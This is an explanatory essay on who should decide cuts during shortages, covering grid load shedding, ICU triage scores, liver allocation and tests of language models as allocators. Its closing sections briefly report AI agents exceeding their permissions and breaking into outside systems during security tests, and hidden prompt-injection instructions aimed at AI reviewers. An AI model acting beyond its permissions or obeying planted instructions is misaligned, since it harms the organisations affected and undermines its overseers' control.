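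The relays cut off some places that most people would have wanted to spare. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a committee of government, regulator and industry, lists two hospitals, Newcastle airport, a water treatment works and three London transport stations. The hospitals switched to backup power. Britain's Grid Code did not require network companies to protect such sites from the relays, and there was no agreed definition of an essential service. Large customers could declare that they had critical functions and should stay connected. Newcastle airport had not done so, according to *Britain's Blackout* by the energy company Drax, so its place in the disconnection order was settled before the storm.

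E3C attributed most of the wider disruption to users' own equipment. Two more hospitals, an oil refinery and a chemicals plant lost their supply because their internal safety systems reacted to the disturbance, and the refinery needed several weeks to resume full operations. About 60 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them could not move until a technician visited. Rail companies cancelled 371 services, and delays lasted into Sunday. The trains' shutdown thresholds probably affected more passengers than the load-shedding relays did, although the engineers who set those thresholds had no role in load shedding.

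On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected themselves on a much larger scale. Dozens switched to backup power after equipment failed on a transmission line. *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (Uptime Institute, 2026) put the drop in demand at more than 3,000 MW, about 3 per cent of the PJM grid's total. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives a figure of 3,800 MW and reports that PJM called it the largest such event in its history. The local utility, Dominion Energy, denied disconnecting anyone. Its spokesperson said that the data centres' own control systems had moved them to backup power, according to *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (The Energy News Beat).

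Backup systems protect data centres' computers from unstable voltage. When the voltage dips, batteries take over at once, and the site may then move to its own generators. Power stations suddenly produce more than customers are using, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* describes a case in July 2024 in which a damaged line caused six faults in 82 seconds and data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid. Some backup systems count voltage dips and, after the third within a minute, stay off the grid until somebody reconnects them by hand.

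The 2024 event did not threaten the grid, although operators had to act to bring the voltage down. Uptime Institute reported that in 2026, a kind of fault that usually clears in milliseconds took more than ten minutes to resolve. Instruments as far away as Illinois could detect the fluctuations, according to Shaver's *Data Centers Are Already Stressing the Grid. Regulators Are Playing Catch-up* (2026).

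No controller chose to disconnect the data centres, and none could have prevented it in time. The disconnection resulted from settings that engineers had already chosen. Energy-Storage.news' *NERC's Level 3 alert puts data centres on notice* reported that NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, described such losses in an alert to the industry as "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". A threshold that is sensible for one data centre can endanger the grid when dozens of its neighbours use a similar one.

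Regulators are therefore trying to change the settings, which takes months. Six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of 2026 (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

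Texas moved sooner. Latitude Media's *As more data centers trip off the grid, ride-through rules gain steam* describes rules, effective from 1 August, that set the minimum times new data centres must stay connected during a disturbance. Existing data centres that drop out must report the cause and correct it within 180 days. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, objected mainly that ERCOT had no legal authority to impose the rules. The dispute was about who may set the thresholds, and nobody in it proposed that a person should approve each disconnection.

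### Minutes

FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) records that on 8 February 2021, a week before the crisis, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, told power companies to prepare for the storm. But the cold disabled far more generation than the companies had planned for. Compulsory power cuts began at 1:23 am on 15 February, according to a federal log in Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021).

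Power stations kept failing, and at about 1:51 am the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz, the level below which conventional generators in Texas may disconnect after nine minutes. ERCOT's controllers quickly ordered several more cuts, bringing the total to 10,500 MW by about 2 am. The frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, barely above the 59.3 Hz at which the first relays act, and then rose. It had been below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another four minutes and 37 seconds, more generators could have disconnected, and their loss could have brought down the whole grid.

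People therefore did make a decision in those minutes, and it worked, but they decided only how much to cut. Rules had already fixed each network company's share, and each company had its own list of circuits. The companies had also been cutting supply for about half an hour already. If the cuts had taken seven minutes to begin, as they did in Adelaide, most of the nine minutes would have passed before anyone lost power.

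The cuts ERCOT ordered eventually grew to 20,000 MW, and some people had no power for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Including those in neighbouring regions, the cuts totalled 23,418 MW, the largest deliberate cut in US history. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) adds that for more than two days Texas was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its peak winter demand that year.

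Austin Energy had planned for a shortage that its software could spread across non-critical circuits by switching each one on for 15 minutes and off for 10. On that cycle, 40 per cent of the rotating load is off at any moment. If the grid operator wants a larger cut, the cycle has to change.

Suppose a city uses 2,000 MW. It protects its critical circuits, keeps others in reserve for under-frequency relays and cannot easily switch off its centre, which leaves 800 MW to rotate. The planned cycle sheds 320 MW. If the operator asks it to shed 500 MW, each rotating circuit has to be off 62.5 per cent of the time, or 25 minutes for every 15 on. At 800 MW all the rotating circuits are off, and faster software could not restore any of them unless the city cut off something outside the rotation.

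Austin's list ran out this way. The American Public Power Association notes that the utility also could not disconnect the network supplying downtown without significant complications. In cold weather, a circuit that returns after hours without power also draws more than it did before the cut, because most of its heaters start together. Thomas Pierpoint, then Austin Energy's vice president of engineering, recalled that the utility had staffed for the worst it expected, but conditions were worse.

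An optimiser might have helped once the list was empty. It could have compared the remaining circuits in seconds, while the staff had to work out what they could still disconnect. But somebody would first have had to give it criteria for circuits outside the plan, and nobody had expected to need any such criteria.

### Hours and days

According to the log, cuts in Texas continued until the morning of 19 February, so there was time to revise a plan that had begun badly. During the same storm, staff at Lincoln Electric System in Nebraska revised their procedure, rotating outages every hour instead of every two hours because of the severe cold. They also warned large customers before cutting them off, so that those customers could shut down normally, and used feeder maps to identify and contact the households that would be next.

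Lincoln's experience is evidence that once a utility has hours instead of minutes, its staff can notice that an existing rule is hurting people and change it before the next group loses supply. Lincoln mostly works by hand and Austin relied on an automated rotation, but comparing them doesn't show that people rotate outages better, because Texas accounted for about 20,000 of the 23,418 MW and Lincoln is outside Texas.

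A forecast gives still more time, and operators use most of it to try to avoid a cut. On Monday 29 June 2026, with extreme heat forecast, PJM called equipment back from maintenance and asked the US Department of Energy for authority to use standby generators. The heat pushed the wholesale price above $1,100 per megawatt-hour on Thursday, but the week passed without compulsory cuts. This account comes from *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* by the blogger kilovar1959 (2026), who wrote before the official reviews were available and thought the margin had been thin.

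The winter storms earlier in 2026 followed a similar course. FERC and NERC found no significant disruption to gas or electricity. They credited earlier preparation and emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the US Energy Secretary direct how power facilities run. Both bodies had recommended much of that preparation, so they had some interest in finding that it worked. NERC's president, Jim Robb, still said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge", according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026).

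In both cases people used the days of warning to find supply. They could also have checked who was on the list, but a forecast is a weak reason to reopen an argument about priorities. Austin Energy had seen ERCOT predict summer-peak shortages that often never came. A gas shortage leaves more time for both tasks because stores and pipelines hold a reserve that a power grid lacks. Germany's load distributor expected stored gas to give it 72 hours or more, long enough for its staff to consider large factories one by one.

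### The doctors' objection to triage committees

A long emergency can still demand quick decisions. The first wave of COVID-19 lasted for months. *Allocating scarce intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Supady, Curtis and colleagues, 2021), a paper by clinicians in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine*, argues that triage committees would still not have been able to keep up, because the shortage kept changing. A hospital might run out of intensive-care beds and, a few hours later, of dialysis machines or ventilators, in several departments at once.

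They also argued that a committee able to decide which of two patients gets a ventilator would struggle to allocate 90 ventilators among 120 patients, with decisions arising at all hours and all over the hospital. If it spent ten minutes on each patient, it would need 20 hours, and by then many of the patients' conditions would have changed. Its members would include intensive-care doctors, who were also in short supply. Doctors at the bedside sometimes find ways to avoid choosing between patients, such as giving more patients shorter dialysis sessions, and a committee that allocates machines might discourage this.

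Supady and colleagues proposed that committees should write the policy, help with especially difficult cases and leave the other decisions to the doctors treating the patients. This keeps deliberation where there is time for it, but gives up the separation that the University of Pittsburgh wanted between the doctor who argues for a patient and the officer who allocates the bed. Supady and colleagues acknowledge that a bedside doctor knows her own patients well but not who is waiting elsewhere in the hospital.

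Their evidence is limited because, by their own account, no hospital system had systematically used triage committees to allocate care in those months. They wrote from experience of overwhelmed hospitals, but they were predicting a failure nobody had observed. Naidoo and Naidoo (2021) drew the opposite lesson in *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, calling for regional triage committees in South Africa, where intensive care was scarce before the pandemic. A region can at least share the work among more people than one hospital can spare.

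Scarce capacity still gets allocated when there is no plan. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* points out that a hospital with no triage plan may admit patients in the order they arrive. Patients who fall ill later or live further from care are then at a disadvantage, even if they would have had a better chance of recovery.

The objection also applies to electricity when orders arrive every half hour, as they sometimes did in Austin. The proposed division of labour applies too, and one of its drawbacks is smaller because a controller can see the load on every feeder in the company's area, whereas a doctor sees one ward. The controller can therefore apply a policy across the whole city without a committee to compare the cases.

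### What speed leaves open

In the fastest emergencies, only automatic equipment can cut supply in time, but this does not favour optimisation over fixed rules. When the frequency is collapsing, an under-frequency relay acts faster than an optimiser because it needs only one local measurement rather than information about the whole network. Optimisers have a clearer advantage when there are a few minutes to act, because a human controller then has time to send commands but not to compare several hundred feeders.

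A lack of time also did not cause Britain's relays to cut off two hospitals. E3C knew of only one similar event in the previous 25 years, in May 2008. Emergencies this rare leave people plenty of time to deliberate but little pressure to do it. Companies and officials had 11 years after the 2008 event to decide which sites the relays should spare, but they still had no definition of an essential service. E3C then set itself a deadline of March 2020 to agree one and began a fundamental review of the relay scheme.

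A better argument for automation is that conditions change after people have fixed the settings. Britain's relays should have cut about 5 per cent of demand but cut only 3 to 4 per cent. One probable reason is that rooftop panels, wind turbines and other small generators had spread across the local networks. When a relay disconnects a circuit's customers, it also disconnects the generators there, and simulations suggest that the grid lost about 550 MW of generation this way. A program that measured each circuit continuously could choose which relays to arm every few minutes, selecting circuits that were using more power than they produced.

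That would improve how the relays apply the criteria and would need no one's approval during the event, but people would still have to tell the program which sites to spare.

People can also correct an automatic cut once the frequency is stable, by reconnecting a hospital and switching off another feeder in its place. This makes an imperfect first choice much easier to accept if the losses in the first few minutes are small, as they were for most British households in 2019. But the damage to the refinery's operations happened before a controller could have intervened. Users like the refinery need suitable settings of their own before an emergency begins.

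## Whether people or formulas allocate better

Settings chosen in time can still protect the wrong users. To compare a committee with a formula, a researcher must measure how often each picks the users who would benefit most, and whether it treats similar users alike. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can see whether each patient survived. After a blackout, nobody knows how much harm disconnecting different feeders would have caused.

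### How well triage teams judge

Between December 2020 and February 2021, researchers ran a fairly realistic rehearsal of Washington's triage procedure, which hides a patient's name, race and address from the team. They gave 11 teams short forms describing real patients from a Seattle intensive care unit. The 37 participants included doctors, nurses and people with experience in medical ethics. For each patient, they judged whether the person would probably leave hospital alive with full treatment, then chose one of five priority categories. The hospital's records showed the actual outcomes.

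Teams discussed each patient for a median of 102 seconds. Including their other discussions, a typical team got through 23 patients in a 90-minute session, or about four minutes per patient. At that pace, one team would need about eight hours for 120 patients, and three teams would need less than three hours. Supady and colleagues had expected 120 patients to take 20 hours. The faster pace answers part of the doctors' objection, although someone first had to fill in the forms from the patients' records.

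The teams' predictions matched the outcome in 71 per cent of cases. The published error rates imply that about 42 per cent of the patients died, so even a team that predicted survival for every patient would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. The teams also predicted survival for nearly half of the patients who died.

To measure how far the teams agreed with one another, the researchers used a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that luck alone would produce:

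κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two teams agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Suppose two teams sort 100 patients, each puts half of them in a high-priority group, and they agree on 80. They would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when the teams agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The researchers used a weighted version, which penalises a disagreement between neighbouring categories less than one between the top and bottom categories.

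The weighted kappa for all 11 teams was 0.53, usually considered moderate agreement. After the first eight sessions, the researchers gave teams example patients for each category and redrew the category boundaries. Kappa was 0.67 among the last three teams, up from 0.51 among the first eight. The examples may well have helped, but the new boundaries also widened the two middle categories, which makes agreement easier, and three teams is a very small sample.

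A more worrying result is that the teams were least reliable at the boundary between the third and fourth categories. In the first eight sessions, 78 per cent of patients in the top category survived, so the teams could recognise a likely survivor. But 33 per cent survived in the fourth category, which was for patients with less than a 25 per cent chance, compared with 29 per cent in the third. In the state health department's own example, with 35 beds for 50 patients, everyone in the third category gets a bed and most people in the fourth do not.

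*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) reports observations of Dutch teams applying a whole set of criteria, whereas Washington's teams only had to predict survival. Eight teams from four hospitals ranked invented patients under national guidelines that would be legally binding in a real shortage. The guidelines begin with medical exclusions and then compare chances of survival, counting only differences of more than 20 per cent. Later steps favour certain health workers and younger age groups, and the last resort is to draw lots.

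The rankings were broadly similar, and all four teams that saw the first set of patients gave the first two beds to the same people. The second set included a 22-year-old woman who had attempted suicide. Under the guidelines, she should have had the first bed. Two teams gave it to her, one ranked her sixth, last among the patients it admitted, and one refused her a bed for a reason not in the guidelines. Two of the same four teams marked down an otherwise healthy man with Down syndrome because he might find it harder to follow instructions and so need a ventilator for longer. The other two discussed that argument but did not use it.

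Some doctors disliked drawing lots so much that they looked for medical differences between patients to avoid it. One said a team could turn a 10 per cent difference into 20 per cent "by carefully considering the story". Another participant did not object to lots, because doctors are often wrong about who will recover.

Hart argued that people need discretion for circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee, and the Dutch teams did find one, because the guidelines did not cover pregnancy. But the doctor who turns 10 per cent into 20 is using discretion to avoid a criterion that the rule-writers chose deliberately, which complicates the case for judgement. Abma and colleagues included patients who would be hard to rank, so their teams probably disagreed more than they would over an ordinary day's admissions, although a shortage also produces many hard cases.

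### The organ-failure score

Two triage officers who enter the same readings into a formula get the same answer. Many American hospitals planned to rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems, including the lungs, heart and kidneys, from zero to four. Patients with lower totals would get priority.

Agreement is of little use if the score ranks patients badly. In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested how well SOFA ranked COVID-19 patients who needed a ventilator. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, both picked at random, the one who died had the worse SOFA score about 59 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and ranking patients by age alone was right 66 per cent of the time.

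The SOFA score also overestimates Black patients' risk of dying relative to white patients'. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 95,549 Black and white patients from 118 American hospitals. A system from Pennsylvania puts everyone with a score below six in the top priority tier. In that tier, 2.7 per cent of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients' stays. Some Black patients who just missed the top tier therefore had as good a chance of survival as white patients inside it.

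Part of the explanation is that the score includes creatinine, a substance in the blood used to assess kidney function. Its average level is higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well. A Black patient whose condition warrants five points may therefore receive six and drop to the second tier.

The effect is real but modest. Pennsylvania's top tier included 66.9 per cent of stays by Black patients and 68.0 per cent of those by white patients. The Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average, but a smaller gap remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, which followed COVID-19 patients in one hospital system, found no significant difference between Black and white patients after a similar adjustment. A triage officer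 who relies on SOFA makes no such adjustment, so the unadjusted gap is closer to what patients would face.

Other studies raise similar concerns. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites research on 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which covered five Yale hospitals, found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to score six or more, but Hispanic patients were not.

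Adding age to the SOFA score makes its predictions of death slightly more accurate for Black and Hispanic patients. In one of the patient groups in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, 12.0 per cent of Black patients died. SOFA alone had predicted 13.6 per cent, and SOFA with age had predicted 13.4 per cent. The improvement was larger for Hispanic patients, of whom 8.9 per cent died. SOFA alone had predicted 13.2 per cent, and SOFA with age had predicted 11.9 per cent. But many people object to age as a criterion, and adding it does not fix the creatinine problem.

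SOFA's main fault is in its data, because the same blood test means different things in different groups. States also adopted the score to ration beds before anyone knew whether it would treat Black and white patients alike. Doctors had designed it to describe how organ failure develops.

### Exchanging patients in Augsburg

A better score might still save many lives. In *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,083 patients from the University Hospital of Augsburg to simulate a full German intensive care unit with 60 beds and another 12, 30 or 60 patients waiting. On each of three days, a triage rule could take beds from some patients to give them to others with better prospects. German law forbade this at the time.

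With no exchanges, about 24 per cent of the patients in the unit died. Choosing at random or by order of arrival made almost no difference. Choosing by SAPS II, another score based on a patient's physical condition, lowered the death rate by up to 18 percentage points, to 5.7 per cent in the scenario with the greatest effect. The reduction was larger with longer queues and more exchanges.

These figures are hard to interpret because they cover only the patients in the beds. Suppose a unit moves out a patient who has a 60 per cent risk of dying and gives the bed to one who has a 10 per cent risk. Mortality in the unit falls, whatever happens to the patient who leaves. Suppose also that he is now certain to die. If the newcomer would have had a 20 per cent risk on an ordinary ward, the exchange raises the expected number of deaths among the two patients from 0.8 to 1.1. If the newcomer would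 certainly have died without the bed, the exchange lowers it from 1.6 to 1.1.

Whether the exchange saves lives therefore depends on how much each patient gains from intensive care. The score has the wrong objective because it predicts survival in intensive care instead of that gain. The hospital's records could not show the gain either, because every patient in them had received a bed. Bartenschlager and colleagues show convincingly that a score can identify likely survivors better than the order of arrival does. Their simulation included no human team, and they recommend that in practice a group of medical and ethical experts make the selection.

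### Britain's liver score

When a donated liver becomes available in Britain, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to estimate how long each person on the waiting list would live with that liver and without it. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the method in 2018, expecting it to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

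The UK's formula for matching livers to patients disadvantaged the young, although its aim should have favoured them because they have more years to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The formula counts only the first five years after a transplant. Most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of those years with a new liver, so the result depends almost entirely on how long they would live without one.

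The formula counts only survival within five years, so it can give a liver to the patient who would gain fewer years over a lifetime. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for an average of 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant, and a 65-year-old for 1.5. With a transplant, each would live for 4.5. The older patient gains three years and the younger gains two, so the formula gives the liver to the older patient. But if the younger patient would live for 30 years with the transplant and three without, and the older for 12 with it and two without, the younger would gain 27 years and the older ten.

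The designers chose five years because longer records were not readily available, as PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) also notes. The formula's objective was therefore determined partly by a gap in the data. A patient group checked the formula and pointed out its effect on young adults in 2015, three years before the scheme began, but the people in charge did not act on the warning.

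The formula's second fault was more obviously absurd. It predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The designers had built a separate model for each group from separate records, so the error was not visible in either model alone. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) used the case to argue for transparency. NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the score's estimates in October 2022, addressing the cancer fault but keeping the five-year limit.

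Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not fall. As livers went to older patients, death rates also evened out across age groups. That could count as an improvement if the aim is for patients to face the same risk of dying while they wait, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to gain the most years of life.

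Narayanan and colleagues also doubt that the formula alone produced the improvement. Britain replaced regional waiting lists with a national one at the same time, which would have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers under almost any formula. The harm to younger patients is clearer. They waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, and their doctors could not override the score.

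Because of the COVID-19 emergency, from late March to 9 July 2020 liver centres could consider giving an offered liver to any of their suitable patients instead of the one the formula had selected.

A wider revision is now under way. *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, describes the draft recommendations of an official review in September 2025. They include a score based more on need, an appeals process, a tool for calculating a patient's score, and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. The charity complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had not taken effect. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* has since reported that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead its implementation.

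Removing age from the inputs would not fix the old objective. Any formula that counts only five years of survival will undervalue a patient who could have lived for 30, whether or not age is an input. A score based openly on need would at least not be presented as a measure of lifetime benefit.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

The liver score uses statistical models that few patients could work through by hand, but a formula can go wrong even when it only adds up points, as one did at Stanford's hospitals in December 2020. The hospitals had about 5,000 initial doses of COVID-19 vaccine and gave each staff member points for age, job and the state's public health guidance. Only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors, who are still in training and treat patients on the wards, were among the first 5,000 people chosen.

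The formula based the points for a job on how common infection was among staff in the same role and department, rather than on how much time a person spent with COVID-19 patients. That was a fault in the objective, because it used past infections among colleagues as a substitute for present danger. The data made the problem worse because residents move between departments and had no fixed location for the formula to use. Most residents were also too old for the extra points for the youngest staff and too young to gain much from the points for age.

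A count of the selected staff by occupation would have exposed the problem in minutes. In a letter of protest, the chief residents claimed that managers had known about the error for two days and decided not to correct it before announcing the list. If that is right, human oversight failed as well as the formula. Stanford apologised and changed its plan after the residents protested.

### Who lost power in Texas

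Infrastructure has no equivalent of the survival records that researchers used to test SOFA, so the best evidence shows who lost supply rather than who should have, and even that is disputed. In *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Juan Pablo Carvallo and colleagues compared night-time satellite images of the state to study the blackouts of February 2021. They found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to go dark as mostly white areas, regardless of income.

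Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) used measures such as mobile phone activity to study outages in Harris County, which includes Houston. They found that outages were more extensive and lasted longer in low-income areas and in minority areas. Flores and colleagues (2023) used hourly outage records for whole counties. They found somewhat worse outages in counties with more Hispanic residents, but no clear pattern by wealth or medical need.

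Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. An average for a county of several million people hides differences between its neighbourhoods, while a satellite passes over at one moment in the night and cannot distinguish a deliberate cut from a broken line. Ethnicity mattered in some way in all three studies, but their findings on income differ, and none can show why a particular feeder stayed on.

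One likely cause of the racial disparity in outages does not require prejudice. When a utility spares a hospital or another critical site, it also spares everyone else on the same feeder. If such sites are more common in white districts, white households will lose power less often. An optimiser that protected the same feeders would produce the same disparity unless somebody added a limit on how unevenly it could spread the cuts. The utilities' switching records could test this explanation much better than satellite images can.

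### The missing gas sites

The clearest mistake in Texas was cutting power to the gas supply. Much of the state's electricity comes from gas, and the wells, compressors and processing plants that deliver the gas need electricity themselves. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas sites they surveyed were not on the lists of critical loads. When utilities cut off those sites, power stations could lose fuel, which deepened the electricity shortage the cuts were meant to relieve.

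If a utility disconnects a 10 MW feeder that supplies a gas compressor, and the compressor feeds a 100 MW power station, the station shuts down once the gas in the pipeline runs down. Demand has then fallen by 10 MW and supply by 100 MW, so operators have to cut another 90 MW of demand. If the next feeder on the disconnection list also supplies a compressor, the same thing happens.

Freezing equipment was the main cause of the fall in gas production. FERC and NERC attributed about a fifth of the decline to loss of power, which includes both deliberate cuts and lines the storm brought down. The deliberate cuts to gas facilities would still have been easy to prevent, because gas companies could have applied for critical status before the storm. Many did not know about the form or did not send it in.

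Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported in 2021 that 67 electricity meters in the fuel supply chain were enrolled in a programme that paid customers to disconnect in an emergency. Such a contract lets customers weigh the payment against their own losses, and the owners of these sites presumably did so. But they had no reason to count the losses of everyone who depended on the power stations they served.

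The fault here lay in the data and the lack of checking. The objective was sound, since nobody wanted to shut down power stations. An optimiser working from the same records would have made the same cuts, perhaps faster. A committee might have done better if one of its members knew the gas industry and thought to ask what was missing from the list. But that question would have been just as useful to whoever was preparing a fixed priority order in the autumn.

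### False claims

Utilities usually worry that customers will exaggerate their importance to get on a list that protects their supply, but customers may also want to stay off the list if being on it brings extra costs. After the 2021 storm, Texas passed laws to identify critical gas sites and require them to prepare their equipment for winter. A draft rule from the state's gas regulator would have let companies decline critical status for a $150 fee. Legislators complained that companies would use this to avoid the cost of winter protection, and the regulator narrowed the exemption.

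When a formula decides, a dishonest applicant knows exactly what to manipulate. In 2007, a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, joined a scheme that paid large customers to buy less electricity when the grid was short. The scheme measured each reduction against the customer's normal purchases. Before the reductions were measured, the mill ran its own generator less than usual and bought more from the grid. It then returned to its usual generation and collected payments for a reduction that never happened. Its owner later agreed to a $10 million penalty.

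Any rule that gives credit for savings gives users a reason to inflate the record of their earlier use. Under Germany's gas plan, for example, a factory would benefit from doing this. The load distributor can guard against it with several years of meter readings, but it can't do much about a newly opened plant, which has no such history.

Transplant medicine shows how people adapt when allocation criteria change. In the 1990s American patients moved up the liver list if they were in intensive care, and the University of Illinois later paid $2 million to settle claims that its hospital had exaggerated how ill patients were. From 2002 the ranking used a score based on blood tests, which are harder to manipulate than admission to intensive care. Germany used the same score, and around 2010 staff at a transplant centre in Göttingen raised patients' scores by reporting dialysis that never took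 place.

A committee may notice that an application looks odd, but it can also be swayed by a moving story, and it has trouble remembering whether it heard the same story last month. Formulas are easier to game but also easier to audit. Investigators uncovered the manipulation at the Göttingen transplant centre because they could compare the centre's reports with patients' records.

### Attacks on the control system

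An attacker who can operate the switches does not need a place on the list. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers while the controllers watched, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most people had power again within hours. A year later, an attack on a substation near Kyiv used malware that could send the commands itself.

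Hand-operated equipment and staff who knew how to use it limited the damage from the 2015 attack. Having a person at the screen did not prevent the attack. A utility that lets an optimiser operate the breakers can still keep such equipment and staff, but it has to keep paying for them and practising manual operation, which will seem less necessary the better the software works.

A less conspicuous attack alters the optimiser's input data rather than the optimiser itself. Control rooms estimate the grid's state from thousands of meter readings and discard any that are inconsistent with the rest. In simplified form, the readings z follow from the state x by z = Hx + e, where H describes the network and e is measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the remainder, z − Hx̂. A large remainder means that some reading is wrong.

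Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 how to get past this check. An attacker who knows H can choose any false shift c and add Hc to the readings. The best estimate then moves to x̂ + c, but the remainder, (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), is the same as before, so the check does not detect the false readings.

Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and is carrying 90. If false readings put the flow at 110 MW, an optimiser will cut off customers to remove a 10 MW overload that does not exist. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their method on simulated grids, and an attacker would need a detailed model of the network and access to many meters. An under-frequency relay is less exposed to this kind of attack because it ignores readings from elsewhere. A human controller who saw the same false readings would probably order the same cut as the optimiser.

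### Language models as allocators

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read evidence that an optimiser cannot use, such as a letter from a bakery explaining that nobody else bakes bread for the region. That makes them a tempting and cheap substitute for a committee. In 2025, researchers ran several experiments to test how these models allocate scarce goods.

Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models pairs of patients who needed the same kidney and compared their choices with those of human respondents. The models weighed the patients' characteristics very differently from people. They also rarely declared a tie, even when the researchers offered a coin toss as an answer. The Dutch doctors had shown the same reluctance, but at least some of them knew they were inventing a difference. A little extra training on human answers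 made the models more consistent and more likely to express indecision.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hosseini and Khanna asked models to divide goods among several people. The models' divisions did not match what people tend to prefer, and the models failed to use money to compensate whoever got the worse share. Some did much better when they could choose from a menu of allocations instead of producing their own. A utility could therefore have an optimiser compute several acceptable plans before a model or a person compares them.

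*The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 language models distribute work among recipients who differed in how productively they used it. Most models favoured total output and accepted severe inequality. A model's general standing as a chatbot did not reliably predict how well it allocated, and its choices changed when its answers had a length limit or the instructions applied social pressure.

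Newer models may do better on all these tests, so the exact results will become outdated, but a utility would still have to test every new model for sensitivity to wording. An optimiser gives the same answer if an engineer renames a feeder, except perhaps in an exact tie. Applicants can also exploit a model's sensitivity to wording. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, and a company could hide a similar instruction in its request for priority.

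The risks grow when a model can act as well as advise. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their permissions during security tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. An optimiser limited to a fixed list of breakers can return a terrible plan, but it cannot search for other systems to help meet its target.

### What a fair comparison would need

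Formulas have impressive results in published studies. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on the use of algorithms to distribute things like hospital appointments, organs and disaster relief. Optimisation often improved waiting times or success rates by as much as 50 per cent. Only about a third of the papers gave ethical reasons for the goal they had chosen, and very few looked for bias. Those reasons matter because, as the liver score shows, a program can do very well on a goal chosen for convenience.

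The review did not cover power grids, and none of the experiments above tested a committee and an optimiser on the same electricity shortage. Comparing their separate results would be misleading because they measure different things. The 71 per cent from Washington is a rate of correct predictions, Augsburg's 5.7 per cent is a death rate, and the simulated gains on model grids are gains in fairness.

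A utility could properly compare a committee with an optimiser without cutting anyone off. It would use the records of a past shortage and leave a few facts out of the database, such as a clinic's recent move or the existence of an unregistered compressor. The committee and the optimiser would get the same feeder loads, the same criteria and the same 20 minutes. Some of the missing facts would arrive during the exercise as phone calls or messages, as in a real emergency. Independent assessors could then calculate the harm from each plan without knowing which had produced it.

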